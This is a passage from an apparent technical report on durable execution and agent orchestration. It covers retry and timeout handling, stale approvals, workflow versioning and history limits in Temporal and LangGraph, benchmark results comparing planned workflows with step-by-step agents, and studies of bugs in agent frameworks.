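Prakash warns that durable is not the same as correct. For example, a worker may send an order and lose the connection before the supplier's reply arrives. When the time limit expires, the supplier may have booked the order, rejected it or never received it. Loop & Retry's *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) argues that most retry code treats this as an ordinary failure, and that this is how agents come to send emails and charge cards twice. It recommends a separate branch in the code for timeouts, in which the agent checks whether the action took effect before trying again.

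For Stock Replenisher, that means searching the supplier's list of orders for its own reference number. If the order is there, the agent records the supplier's order number and continues. If it isn't, the supplier may still be processing the request, so waiting a few minutes and searching again reduces the risk of missing it. If the supplier offers nothing to search, Loop & Retry advises leaving a record for later reconciliation, so that someone can compare the agent's orders with the supplier's invoices.

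LangChain gives similar advice for LangGraph and adds that the outcome stays unknown even when an idempotency key prevents duplicates. The agent still has to ask the supplier whether the order exists.

After a crash, Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), an experimental package for long-running agents, repeats an interrupted tool call only if the tool is safe to repeat. Otherwise it tells the model that the call was interrupted and lets the model decide what to do. This is more flexible than a fixed rule because the model can check the supplier's orders or write an email. But the developer must still mark correctly which tools are safe to repeat, and the model may simply order again.

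A person may also never reply, such as a supplier who was asked about delivery dates. A durable timer reliably wakes the agent after, say, five days, but the developer or the model still has to decide whether to ask again, call a different supplier or tell the manager.

### Prices that change during the approval

On Monday the chosen supplier quotes €4,200. By the time the manager approves on Wednesday, the price has risen to €4,900. Replay returns Monday's quote by design, so the workflow code can easily place an order based on the outdated price. Depending on the supplier's rules, that order fails or goes through at €4,900.

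*There Is No Now* (Andreenko, 2026) describes the same problem in software releases. An agent writes version 17 of a change, and while a person is reading it, the agent produces version 18. The person then clicks "approve". Because there is a fresh approval and a newer version, the release system releases version 18, which nobody has read. Accurate clocks don't help, because the approval did come after version 18.

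An approval should therefore name exactly what the person approved. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, like the sketch, gives each approval request an ID and ignores any decision with a different ID. If the supplier announces a new price on Tuesday, the code can create a second request with a new ID, so a late click on Monday's email has no effect.

Phillip's sample system lacks this protection. Its decision records contain the approver, verdict, comment and time, but not the document version. If a submitter replaces a rejected document and an approval of the old version arrives late, the system could apply that approval to the new one.

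Matching IDs doesn't catch an unannounced price change. After the approval, the agent should ask the supplier for the price again in a new activity, because replay would return the old activity's result from the history. If the new price is higher than the manager approved, the code has to send another approval request and clear the old decision. Otherwise its next wait would end immediately with Wednesday's approval. The manager could also approve a maximum, such as €4,500, to avoid a second delay for small increases.

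The price could still change in the seconds between this check and the order. Only the supplier can prevent a purchase at the changed price, by letting the order state the expected price and rejecting the order if that price no longer applies.

Permissions go out of date in the same way. The manager's spending limit may have dropped on Tuesday, or the company may have withdrawn the agent's authority to buy from this supplier. If the workflow checked permissions before the wait, its history still contains Monday's result. The workflow should check them after the wait, just before placing the order.

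### New code during a long wait

A team that releases new software every working day will make about 17 releases during one purchase. If a developer adds a budget check before the request for quotes, a run that started earlier won't have that check in its history. When the goods arrive and a worker replays the run with the new code, the first command doesn't match the history and replay stops.

Chavis (2026) explains in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* that the usual answer for a long time was patching. The developer adds a branch to the code that checks whether the run started before or after the change. Because runs can last for weeks or years, the branches pile up and make the code hard to read.

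Temporal's *Worker Versioning* describes a newer method. A developer can pin a type of workflow so that each run finishes on the version of the code it started with. Runs can instead move to new versions automatically, but then the developer still needs patches. Pinning is simple for Stock Replenisher, but workers must keep running the old code until the last purchase that uses it is finished. With daily releases, about 17 old versions could be running side by side. Pinned runs also keep old faults, so if Monday's code contains a mistake in the order step, a correction on Tuesday won't reach the purchases already waiting for approval.

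For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends combining pinning with planned upgrades. Its Continue-as-New feature lets a long workflow end its current run and start a new one with a fresh history, and the new run can use the latest code. Stock Replenisher could do this just after placing an order, passing on only the order number and the expected delivery date. The new run would then wait for the goods while depending on very little from the old code.

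If the released code is faulty, the team may not be able to wait for an upgrade point. Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* lists options that include moving a run to a corrected version and resetting it to an earlier point. A reset can leave the workflow with no record of an order that the supplier has already received. For runs that have already ended, the guide warns that developers may need to compensate for important effects outside the system.

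Replay also can't detect a change in what a recorded value means. In *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, van Dongen gives the example of a tool that scores fraud risk from 0 to 10, which a new version changes to a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that received a 10 from the old tool and resumed on the new code would treat the most suspicious transaction as safe. In the purchasing agent, the get_quotes activity might change from a price per bolt to a price per box of 100. The new code would then read a recorded price of €0.42 per bolt as the price of a box, and calculate €42 for 10,000 bolts instead of €4,200. The commands still match, so Temporal raises no error. Pinning prevents this because the same version that recorded the number also reads it.

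### A history that grows too long

Every activity adds events to a run's history, which Temporal caps at 51,200 events or 50 MB (*Workflow Execution limits*). Warnings begin at 10,240 events or 10 MB, and Temporal terminates the run at the limit. Mistral's workflow product has the same limits.

Phillip estimates about eight events for an activity and about four for a timer or a signal, so the purchase in the sketch needs around 50. But if the agent waits for the delivery by checking the order's status once an hour for three weeks, it uses 504 timers and 504 activities, or about 6,000 events. Checking once a minute would use up the allowance in just under three days, and Temporal would terminate the run before the order arrived.

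Agents that hold long conversations are likely to reach the size limit first, because Temporal records the arguments of every activity as well as its result. If each model call receives the whole conversation so far and the conversation grows by 10 KB per turn, the calls add 10 KB, 20 KB, 30 KB and so on. After n turns the history holds

10 KB × n(n + 1) / 2,

which reaches 50 MB after about 100 turns. By then the agent has used only a few thousand of its events. Temporal also rejects any single item larger than 2 MB. The remedy is to keep the conversation in a separate store and record only a reference to it, so that each turn adds its own text once.

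A long history also slows recovery, since a new worker has to read and replay all of it. A reply in the Temporal forum thread *Design for coordinator workflow with potentially large history* notes this slowdown and recommends Continue-as-New.

Starting a new run solves both problems, but the new run has only the data the old one passed to it. If the developer forgets to pass the request ID, the new run will ignore the manager's approval. The new run also has a new run ID, which is another reason to base idempotency keys on the workflow ID.

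### Saving the exact position instead

Vanlightly points out that workflow code has to be deterministic only because recovery runs it again. If an engine could restore a program to the exact line where it stopped, with all its variables, the code could freely read the clock or draw random numbers.

*Durable execution without history replay* (Abdelrahman, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. Its compiler and runtime save the program's continuation, which is its current position and the data it still needs. After a crash, the runtime loads the continuation and resumes from there. Recovery time depends on how much data the program still needs rather than on how much work it has already done.

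Abdelrahman compared the prototype with Temporal while increasing the number of recorded steps from 10 to 1,000. The live data stayed at about 4 KB.

| Recorded steps | Temporal, replaying the history | Prototype, loading the position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 61 milliseconds | 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | About 1.7 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds |

Abdelrahman is building a product around the method, and the figures leave out the time it takes to start a new worker. Stock Replenisher records only four activities and spends weeks waiting, so the saving is too small to notice. An agent that makes thousands of quick tool calls could benefit more, and not having to follow the rules about deterministic code would help every developer.

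Saved positions are likely to cause difficulty when the code changes. A changed program can often still use a history, which records that the agent requested quotes and received three. A saved position is tied to one compiled program, and Abdelrahman lists versions of programs and checkpoints among the unsolved problems, along with large amounts of live data. The agent also can't tell from a saved position whether the supplier booked an order just before a crash, so orders still need idempotency keys.

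### Are framework checkpoints durable execution?

In *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution*, published by the company Diagrid in February 2026, Schneider (2026) argues that LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) save an agent's state but leave the hardest work to the developer. They don't detect a crashed process or restart its run, and they don't prevent two processes from resuming the same run. Restate's van Dongen argues much the same, adding that a library can't supervise itself because it stops when its process does. Both companies sell rival products. Schneider recommends Dapr Workflows, in which a saved reminder restarts the workflow after a crash, and van Dongen recommends Restate.

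LangChain's documentation largely confirms this criticism for the LangGraph library. LangChain's *Durable execution* tells developers that they already have durable execution if they use a checkpointer. But after a failure, their own program still has to resume the run. The library can stop cleanly before a planned restart by finishing the current super-step and saving a checkpoint, but this doesn't help with a sudden crash.

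Some of the disagreement is about the definition. LangChain uses "durable execution" for a process that saves its progress so that it can continue later. Prakash's definition also requires the program to run again automatically after a failure. If Stock Replenisher ran on the LangGraph library alone and its machine restarted during the three-week wait, its checkpoint would be safe in the database, but the agent would do nothing until somebody noticed and resumed it.

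This criticism doesn't apply to LangChain's server, which is a separate product from the library. LangChain says that each worker on the server records a heartbeat during a run. Every two minutes, a sweeper checks for runs whose heartbeat has stopped and puts them back in the queue for another worker. The database ensures that only one worker handles each attempt, which also answers much of Schneider's point about two processes resuming the same run. Schneider's post doesn't mention the server. An older copy of LangChain's documentation also describes the sweeper, so the server probably had it when Schneider wrote.

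| System | How it notices a crash | How the run starts again |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph library | It doesn't | The developer's program calls the graph again |
| LangChain's server | A sweep every two minutes finds the missing heartbeat | The server puts the run back in the queue |
| Temporal | A time limit expires, after 10 seconds for workflow code and a period the developer sets for activities | The Temporal Service gives the work to another worker |

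Schneider also argues that the frameworks would have to rebuild their runtimes to offer real durability. LangChain's server is evidence against this, since it adds a queue and a supervisor to a system that still recovers from checkpoints. Google's ADK and CrewAI offer weaker recovery. According to Schneider, Google's documentation makes the caller responsible for noticing a failure, although ADK reuses completed tool results when someone resumes the run. CrewAI restarts nothing after a crash, even in its paid version, and its task replay covers only the most recent run.

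Some of Van Dongen's more detailed objections are stronger than others. One concerns a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after sending the email, resuming from a checkpoint saved before the tool started runs the whole tool again. But Temporal warns of the same problem with its own activities, and advises developers to split such a function into three. LangGraph developers can wrap each action in a task. In both systems, the developer decides how small the recorded steps are.

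Another objection is that when one of ten parallel agents fails, some or all of the others may have to repeat their work. LangGraph's pending writes already prevent this for agents that have finished, but not for those still running.

The objection about new code is stronger. LangChain calls its deployment product a durable execution engine and promises that runs survive code revisions. Runs do survive, but LangGraph doesn't compare the new graph with the old one. Temporal can pin a run to its original code, or stop it when the commands don't match the run's history. LangChain also promises to resume a run from the exact point of interruption, but an interrupted node starts again from its first line.

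With an engine, someone has to run the Temporal Service and its database, or pay for a hosted version, and keep workers available. If no worker is running, the service can schedule the work but nothing will carry it out. Van Dongen adds that a team whose durable runs all depend on one database in one place has only moved the weak point to that database.

Teams can combine the two designs. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets developers run a LangGraph graph on Temporal, with time limits and retry policies for its nodes and tasks. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* presents a wrapper that helps sessions of Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents survive crashes. For a handful of code reviews a day, a checkpoint and a programmer who notices failures are probably enough. A company with a thousand purchase orders waiting on suppliers can't rely on someone noticing, and would need either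 a durable execution engine or a server like LangChain's.

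## AgentOrch: planning the whole workflow in advance or deciding step by step

A LangGraph developer fixes a task's steps beforehand, while Prakash's purchasing agent picks each action as it goes. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what a model gains and loses by planning everything in advance.

AgentOrch uses 650 procedures from working automations on Workato, a service that connects business software. Several of the researchers work for Workato. Each procedure came with about five sets of inputs and conditions, 3,220 in all, and the model had 64 tools. In the planned mode, the model writes one complete workflow, with any branches and loops, before it sees an input. Software then runs that workflow on every input without calling the model again. In the step-by-step mode, the model reads the input, makes one tool call, reads the result and chooses the next call.

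Suppose a procedure opens a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, for each complaint and posts the ticket's number in a Slack channel. A workflow planned in advance has to specify which field of Jira's reply will contain the number. A model that decides step by step reads the reply and copies the number.

Liu and colleagues scored each run in two ways. Orchestration accuracy gives partial credit, half for making the prescribed tool calls in the right order with the right arguments and half for making the right changes in the outside systems. Final accuracy counts a run as correct only if both the changes and the final output are right.

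### What each mode scored and cost

| Model | Orchestration accuracy, planned | Orchestration accuracy, step by step | Final accuracy, planned | Final accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 4.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 10.3% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.9% | 68.4% | 32.3% | 55.3% |

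Step-by-step work had higher orchestration accuracy than planning in advance with all 31 models, averaging 46.4% against 13.8%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that this gap shrank by about 79% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 5 Thinking, from 40.7 points to 8.5. The gap in final accuracy hardly shrank, from 25.7 points to 23.0. The newest planned workflows mostly make the right calls, but they still end with a wrong change or output much more often than step-by-step work does.

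On average, 70.7% of planned runs failed to give a result to score, compared with 0.5% of step-by-step runs. With Claude Opus 5 Thinking, only 6.2% of planned runs gave no result. The planned runs that did give a result scored about 47% on average, roughly the same as step-by-step runs. This comparison favors planning, because those planned runs probably came more often from strong models and easy procedures.

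The planned mode's average accuracy fell from 18.8% on procedures with one or two tool calls to 8.3% on those with six or more, while step-by-step accuracy stayed between 45% and 47%. Showing the model the input before it wrote the plan made almost no difference.

However, planning in advance takes far fewer model calls and fewer output tokens. Claude Opus 5 Thinking made 650 calls when planning, one for each procedure, and 11,964 when deciding step by step. Across the 16 models with usage figures, deciding step by step took 15 to 35 times as many calls and 1.4 to 5.3 times as many output tokens. The difference grows as a procedure is reused. If a company ran one procedure a thousand times, Claude would need one call to plan it in advance and about 3,700 to decide it step by step. A person can also read a planned workflow before it runs, and one correction then applies to every later run.

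### Writing a better plan

Liu and colleagues also had models build the workflow one node at a time, with a validator that either accepted each node or returned an error. The models still saw no inputs or results. The table gives the orchestration accuracy of the six models they tested this way.

| Model | Whole plan at once | Plan built piece by piece | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
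| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2% | 22.8% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 14.1% | 27.3% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B Thinking | 33.0% | 41.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.4% | 8.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.8% | 6.9% | 41.8% |

The average gain was 9.98 points, but the first two models account for three quarters of it and the last one got worse. The test included none of the strongest models, so a model that already writes mostly valid plans may gain less. Step-by-step work remained ahead with all six models.

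In another test, models could revise their workflows over three rounds after seeing the results of running them. All eight models improved, by 6.2 points on average, and the gain was almost as large on inputs not used in the revision. Most of the gain came from workflows that could not run at first. Of the 641 that the models repaired, 84% had failed checks on the arguments of tool calls or on references between steps, such as the field that holds the ticket number. With three of the models, returning only the error messages from these checks, without running the workflows, gave about three quarters of the improvement. An orchestrator that accepts plans from a model should therefore check arguments and references before the first step starts.

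Training five models on 3,000 other procedures and their correct workflows also raised their accuracy by 12.2 points on average. Qwen3.8 27B rose from 28.6% to 42.0%, still well below the 53.3% it reached by deciding step by step without training.

### Graphs whose nodes are agents

AgentOrch's workflows make no model calls while they run, so the benchmark's results don't carry over directly to graphs whose nodes are agents, such as the code review. The code review graph fixes only the order of the work. Reviewer A still decides which functions to read, and checker A can understand findings that arrive in an unexpected form. A graph of agents may avoid many of the errors that stopped AgentOrch's workflows, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

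Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested graphs of this kind by giving 354 coding tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with parallel subagents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. Claude Code used its dynamic workflows. Like Anthropic's 70-bug test, the study compares a team with a single agent, so it can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of extra agents.

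Claude Code did better with workflows on the longest tasks and worse on the short ones. Of 28 tasks that call for thousands of lines of code across dependent stages, it completed six with workflows and two without. Of 100 fixes to existing software, it completed 59 with workflows and 83 without. Kimi Code also did worse on the short tasks with subagents, while Codex did equally well with or without them. Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as single-agent runs and usually took longer.

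One Kimi Code run shows how waiting for a whole batch of subagents can ruin a job. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming each had two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. The main agent never assembled or tested the program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

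*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well a model manages subagents. It gave twelve models the same subagents and a tool for writing workflows. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 192 of 258 rounds. Every model gave its subagents access to far more files than they opened. The benchmark doesn't compare planning in advance with deciding step by step, and no study seems to have made AgentOrch's comparison of the two in workflows whose nodes are agents.

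### DynaFlow: learning when to write a workflow

Claude Code's losses on short tasks suggest that models also need to learn when a workflow isn't worth starting. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a main agent to choose, for each question, whether to answer directly, use a tool or write a JavaScript workflow for subagents. The workflows use the same agent(), parallel() and pipeline() functions as Claude Code. When a workflow ends, the main agent receives its results and a record of each subagent's work, then can answer or write another workflow. It therefore plans each workflow in advance but decides what to do next after each one ends.

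The main agent is Qwen3.5-27B, and its subagents are copies of the same model without its additional training. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, wrote the training examples. The main agent first trained on 2,257 workflows that had led to correct answers, then on 712 of them that passed a review by another model. The reviewer rejected workflows that presented a guess as a fact, steered a checker towards an expected answer, or did not give a later agent the results it needed.

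Of the test's 688 questions, 200 came from HotpotQA and required combining facts from several sources. The other 488 covered mathematics and science.

| Method | All questions | Mathematics and science | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model answers directly | 71.5% | 81.4% | 47.5% |
| Untrained model must write workflows | 75.9% | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| AFlow (ready-made workflows) | 76.5% | 88.5% | 47.0% |
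| Self-Refine (one agent revises its own answer) | 77.2% | 89.1% | 48.0% |
| DynaFlow chooses whether to write a workflow | 87.9% | 89.3% | 84.5% |
| DynaFlow must write workflows | 88.1% | 90.0% | 83.5% |

DynaFlow beat Self-Refine, the strongest baseline, by 10.9 points, but 71 of its 75 extra correct answers were on HotpotQA. Self-Refine, unlike DynaFlow, couldn't search the web.

The comparison with the untrained model is fairer because both models had the same tools and subagents. When both had to write workflows, training raised the score by 12.2 points, with most of the gain in mathematics and science. The untrained model did worse on those subjects with workflows than without them, so a model that can write a valid workflow may still write one that makes its answers worse.

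When DynaFlow could choose whether to write a workflow, it answered 47% of the questions directly and got only one fewer right overall than when it had to write one. It used an average of 2.4 subagents per question instead of about 4.2. The paper gives no token counts, so it's unclear how much money this saved.

### The whole procedure in one prompt

A graph can also do worse than a single agent with good instructions. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared two ways of having Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow a customer-service procedure. In one, the prompt contained the entire procedure, and the model tracked its place in it. In the other, LangGraph gave the model the instructions for one node at a time, and an extra model call chose the next node wherever the procedure branched.

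Each version held 200 conversations per procedure with a simulated customer. Another copy of Claude Sonnet graded the conversations, and one counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for completing the task.

| Procedure | Failures, whole procedure in prompt | Failures, LangGraph | Cost per conversation, prompt | Cost per conversation, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 nodes | 11.5% | 24.0% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
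| Zoom support, 14 nodes | 0.5% | 9.0% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims, 55 nodes | 5.0% | 17.0% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The single prompt also had the higher average quality score in all 15 comparisons. Because Claude might favour its own unconstrained style, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same conversations. GPT-4.1 favoured the single prompt in 11 of the 15 comparisons and LangGraph in none, but the difference in how natural the conversations sounded mostly disappeared.

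Many of LangGraph's failures came from choosing the wrong branch. In the insurance procedure, an error about the type of claim led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision about coverage. But LangGraph doesn't require a developer to hide the rest of the procedure from the model. A node's prompt could include all of it, and ordinary code could choose the branch when the test is simple. The study shows that one common way of building such graphs works badly, which is a narrower finding than its title suggests.

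One of its examples is also weak evidence. A simulated customer planning a trip for four gives a budget of €2,600 and later explains that this is per person. Dennis and colleagues say the graph lost this detail, but in the printed excerpt the customer hadn't mentioned it until that explanation.

The experiments didn't test long parallel work. Each task was one conversation, with no tools and nothing to run in parallel, and the longest procedure took up about 2% of the model's context window. An agent reviewing hundreds of files would fill that window, and a prompt can't restart the agent after a crash. Dennis and colleagues say that orchestration may still help when a task needs several models, outside systems or open-ended exploration. But for a support conversation that fits in one prompt, their results are a good reason to try the prompt first.

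### Taking the model out of the control loop

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite for work that a company repeats thousands of times. In their system, a model writes a workflow's code once. The code then decides what happens next and may call a model only for a narrow job the developer has defined, such as reading a field from a document. The lead authors work for the company XY.AI Labs.

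The model only fills in short functions inside tested templates, and the result runs on Temporal. Before deployment, software scans the code for security faults, checks its syntax and types, runs it on test data and compares its output with known answers. If a check fails, the model tries again with the error message. AgentOrch's basic planned mode doesn't retry failures this way, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results.

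On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and its arguments, the system produced correct code for 384. The final check caught the other 16 before deployment. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens each time, so the two cost the same after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 runs.

After 1,000 runs, the compiled version had used about one fifty-seventh as many tokens as asking the model each time. It also answered in 4.5 milliseconds instead of about two seconds. The token saving depends on reusing the code, because writing it takes 17 times as many tokens as asking the model once.

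Code alone did badly on 5,680 scanned invoices, whose layouts vary and whose text contains scanning errors.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Code that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model handles the whole request | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The second method matched the model on key fields and beat it on line items. It took 10.3 seconds per document on average, but retries made some documents very slow, up to about three minutes. It is also the method closest to a graph of agents, because code controls the order of steps and a model does the reading.

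In another of their examples, an insurer must decide whether to approve a drug. A model extracts facts such as the diagnosis and body mass index from the doctor's notes. Code then sends any implausible values to a person and otherwise applies the insurer's rules. An auditor can trace the decision to a line of code, although the model may still have misread the notes.

### Which tasks suit a fixed graph

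A fixed graph requires knowing the steps beforehand. That is possible when filing an insurance claim, but usually not when finding the cause of an unfamiliar software fault, because each discovery changes where to look next. Roitman recommends deciding step by step for such exploratory work and planning first when the task is well defined. Even with known steps, AgentOrch's plans failed when the model got the details of a tool call wrong. The case for a fixed graph is much stronger when the procedure will run many times, since that justifies the effort of testing it.

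Independent parts, such as the three file reviews, are a second reason to use one. A small fix to one function has no such parts, and dividing it adds handovers and uses more tokens. This fits Claude Code's gains on the largest coding tasks and its losses on the short ones. A customer-service conversation has no independent parts either, because each question depends on the last answer.

The outputs should also be easy to check, because a fixed graph passes a mistake on to every later step. Compiled AI could reject bad code by comparing its output with known answers. DynaFlow's workflows solved all 90 competition mathematics problems, where agents could test a formula on small numbers. On graduate-level science questions, the workflows scored 84.8%, below Self-Refine's 88.4%, and in some of the failures an early mistake misled the agents meant to check it.

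Many tasks have only some of these features. For those, Roitman suggests fixing the main steps and letting an agent decide what to do within each one. The code review already works this way. A Beads agent can add a file partway through, but a Claude Code script needs more planning to allow this, because it must either include a loop that starts another review or return the finding so that Claude can write a second workflow.

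## What breaks in practice: bug reports from orchestration frameworks

A workflow can also fail because a developer connected its steps wrongly or because the framework running it has a bug. Developers report both kinds of problem on GitHub, and researchers have sorted thousands of these reports.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) separates three kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. Suppose the code review's report leaves out a serious fault in file B. LangGraph may have lost reviewer B's findings while saving the state, which would be a framework defect that could affect other teams until LangChain fixed it. Or the developer may have forgotten the edge from review B to check B, so the check never ran because of a wiring mistake in that one workflow. Or all the software may have worked, and reviewer B overlooked the fault. A better prompt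 or a second reviewer might prevent this last kind of failure.

### Wiring mistakes

Chen and colleagues, who described the $47,000 loop, collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks. They classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning the fault lies in how someone connected the steps and is visible in the workflow's definition. The rest concerned configuration, the environment or the quality of a model's answers.

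| Category | Example from the reports |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A LangGraph developer adds a node but no edge to it, and LangGraph compiles the graph anyway |
| Broken data handoffs | A step in Microsoft Agent Framework sends a type of message that no later step accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A LangGraph step sends the run to "researcher_tool_node", but the node's name is "researcher_tools" |
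| Corrupted shared state | Parallel LangGraph workers write to a field that has no reducer |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow in Microsoft Agent Framework contains a smaller one but never connects the input it needs |
| Role and interrupt violations | An AutoGen manager that should only decide whose turn it is also gets tools of its own |

Only about a quarter of the 783 bugs are visible in the graph's structure. The rest depend on how a step or field behaves. For example, a sample workflow in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit lacked a reducer, and it failed only on batches large enough to need several workers.

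Chen and colleagues worked out the categories from 31 of the reports but don't say how many bugs fall into each, so their study can't show which mistake is most common.

### Checking a graph without running it

Chen and colleagues also built APSIS, a program that looks for wiring mistakes before any agent starts. It translates the graph the framework builds from the developer's code into a list of facts, including the steps, the edges between them, the fields each step reads and writes, and how each field merges updates. The facts have the same form for all six frameworks APSIS supports, so one set of checks works for all of them.

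APSIS then works out which steps lead to which others and compares the result with twelve patterns. The main pattern for lost updates is:

warn(c) ⇐ lastValue(c), writes(u, c), writes(v, c), u ≠ v, ¬reaches(u, v), ¬reaches(v, u)

APSIS warns about a field if two different steps write to it, new values replace old ones, and no path leads from either step to the other, which means the steps may run at the same time. Checks A and B would match this pattern if the developer of the code review workflow forgot the reducer on the list of confirmed faults.

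If the developer ran the checks one after another, a path would connect them and the pattern wouldn't match. But check B's list would still replace check A's, so the report would lose A's faults. The graph looks the same as one in which the developer wants to keep only the latest value.

Another pattern covers the case where file C skips its check and LangGraph writes the report twice. APSIS looks for parallel branches of different lengths that meet at a step without a barrier. In two real projects, one of them NVIDIA's toolkit, Chen and colleagues found steps that ran more than once because they had no barrier.

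In a test on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each, APSIS found 84% of the faults and warned about 8% of the corrected workflows, so 91% of its warnings were right. Without the checks that depend on the behaviour of steps and fields, it found only 50% of the faults. In the same test, three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, found 77% to 88% of the faults but also warned about 49% to 67% of the corrected workflows.

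Half of the workflows in this test were faulty, probably a far higher share than a team would see in practice. If only one in ten were faulty, the same detection rates would make about 54% of APSIS's warnings correct, and about 15% of Claude Opus 4.8's. A check takes less than a second, so a false warning from APSIS wastes only the time a developer spends reading it.

The frameworks' own validators caught none of the 135 faults, but developers seldom file a bug report about a mistake that the framework has already caught, so a sample drawn from bug reports would include few of the faults that validators catch. The test also left out faults that don't show in the workflow's definition, so 84% isn't the share of all failures that APSIS would prevent.

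Better evidence comes from 21 open-source projects in which APSIS found 36 unknown bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Several involve resuming, retrying or stopping:

| Project | Bug |
|---|---|
| TradingAgents | A resumed run could load a checkpoint from a graph with a different shape |
| OctoBot | Runs shared one place for the thread ID, so an approval could resume the wrong run |
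| PipesHub | After a retry, later steps could still read the task's old result |
| DATAGEN | A loop had a limit on its number of steps, but the run could never reach it |

The TradingAgents bug can occur because LangGraph doesn't compare a saved run with the current graph. The OctoBot bug is more alarming because a person's approval of one action could release a different one.

One of the 36 bugs was in LangChain's create_agent function, which builds a graph for the developer, so the mistake was the framework's, not the developer's. If cached or pre-approved results had already answered all of a model's tool calls, the graph followed a route back to the model that didn't exist, and the run crashed.

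None of the twelve patterns covers an action that repeats when a node restarts. In the LangGraph example where the programmer approves one report and the node posts another, the graph is correct, but the lines inside one node are in the wrong order.

### Defects in the frameworks

In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,669 bug reports about AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. They estimated how common each cause was from a sample of 1,000 reports, 250 for each framework except MetaGPT. Nearly a third of the sampled reports came from wrong settings or developers misusing the framework's functions, not from defects in the framework.

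Zhang and colleagues came closer to counting real defects because they kept only reports that had led to a change in the framework's core. They studied 409 bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. The table shows the causes in each study that relate most directly to saved state.

| Cause | Zhu and colleagues, 1,000 reports | Zhang and colleagues, 409 fixed bugs |
|---|---|---|
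| Serialization | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Concurrency | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Memory persistence, or handling of state and resources | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Serialization converts data in a program's memory into a form that software can save or send, and back again. Frameworks depend on it whenever they write a checkpoint to a database. Zhang and colleagues found that when LangChain saved a certain kind of chat history, the model's messages lost the details of its tool calls. An agent that resumed from that history might repeat those calls, because the history wouldn't show that it had already made them. The maintainers acknowledged the problem but, instead of fixing it, recommended moving to LangGraph's newer memory features.

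AutoGen had several faults of this kind. Some agents lost their model context when a program saved and reloaded them. In another case, AutoGen started a state write before the previous one had finished, so writes could arrive in the wrong order. An AutoGen graph also kept leftover state from its first run, which made later runs fail.

Zhang and colleagues could identify what triggered 273 of the bugs. Saving a component was a trigger in only 16 of them, loading one in 7, and running the same thing repeatedly in 8. But developers also seem to test the code that manages memory, state and data less, since only 45% of fixes to it came with tests, compared with 66% of fixes to the code that coordinates agents.

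Crashes make up 54% of the bugs in Zhang and colleagues' study but only 5.5% in Zhu and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues counted any bug with an error message or stack trace as a crash or error, while Zhu and colleagues counted only programs that stopped or couldn't do their main job as crashes. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, 76% of the reports described incorrect behaviour. Bugs with error messages are probably also easier to fix, which would raise the share of crashes among fixed bugs.

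Neither study has a category for retrying or resuming, so neither can show how often those operations fail. Only 17 of the 409 fixed bugs came from LangGraph, too few to judge its checkpoints.

### Problems in multi-agent projects

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that arise when several agents work together. A language model and then a human reviewer narrowed 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects down to 944.

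Orchestration and execution made up 22.0% of the issues, and memory and state 14.7%. Without the 13.2% that were feature requests, these shares rise to about 25% and 17%. The sample includes CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK, but not LangGraph, Claude Code, Beads or Temporal.

The most common orchestration problem was handing work from one agent to another (62 issues), followed by steps running in the wrong order (40). In one PraisonAI workflow, parallel tasks kept repeating and the step that should have combined their results never ran.

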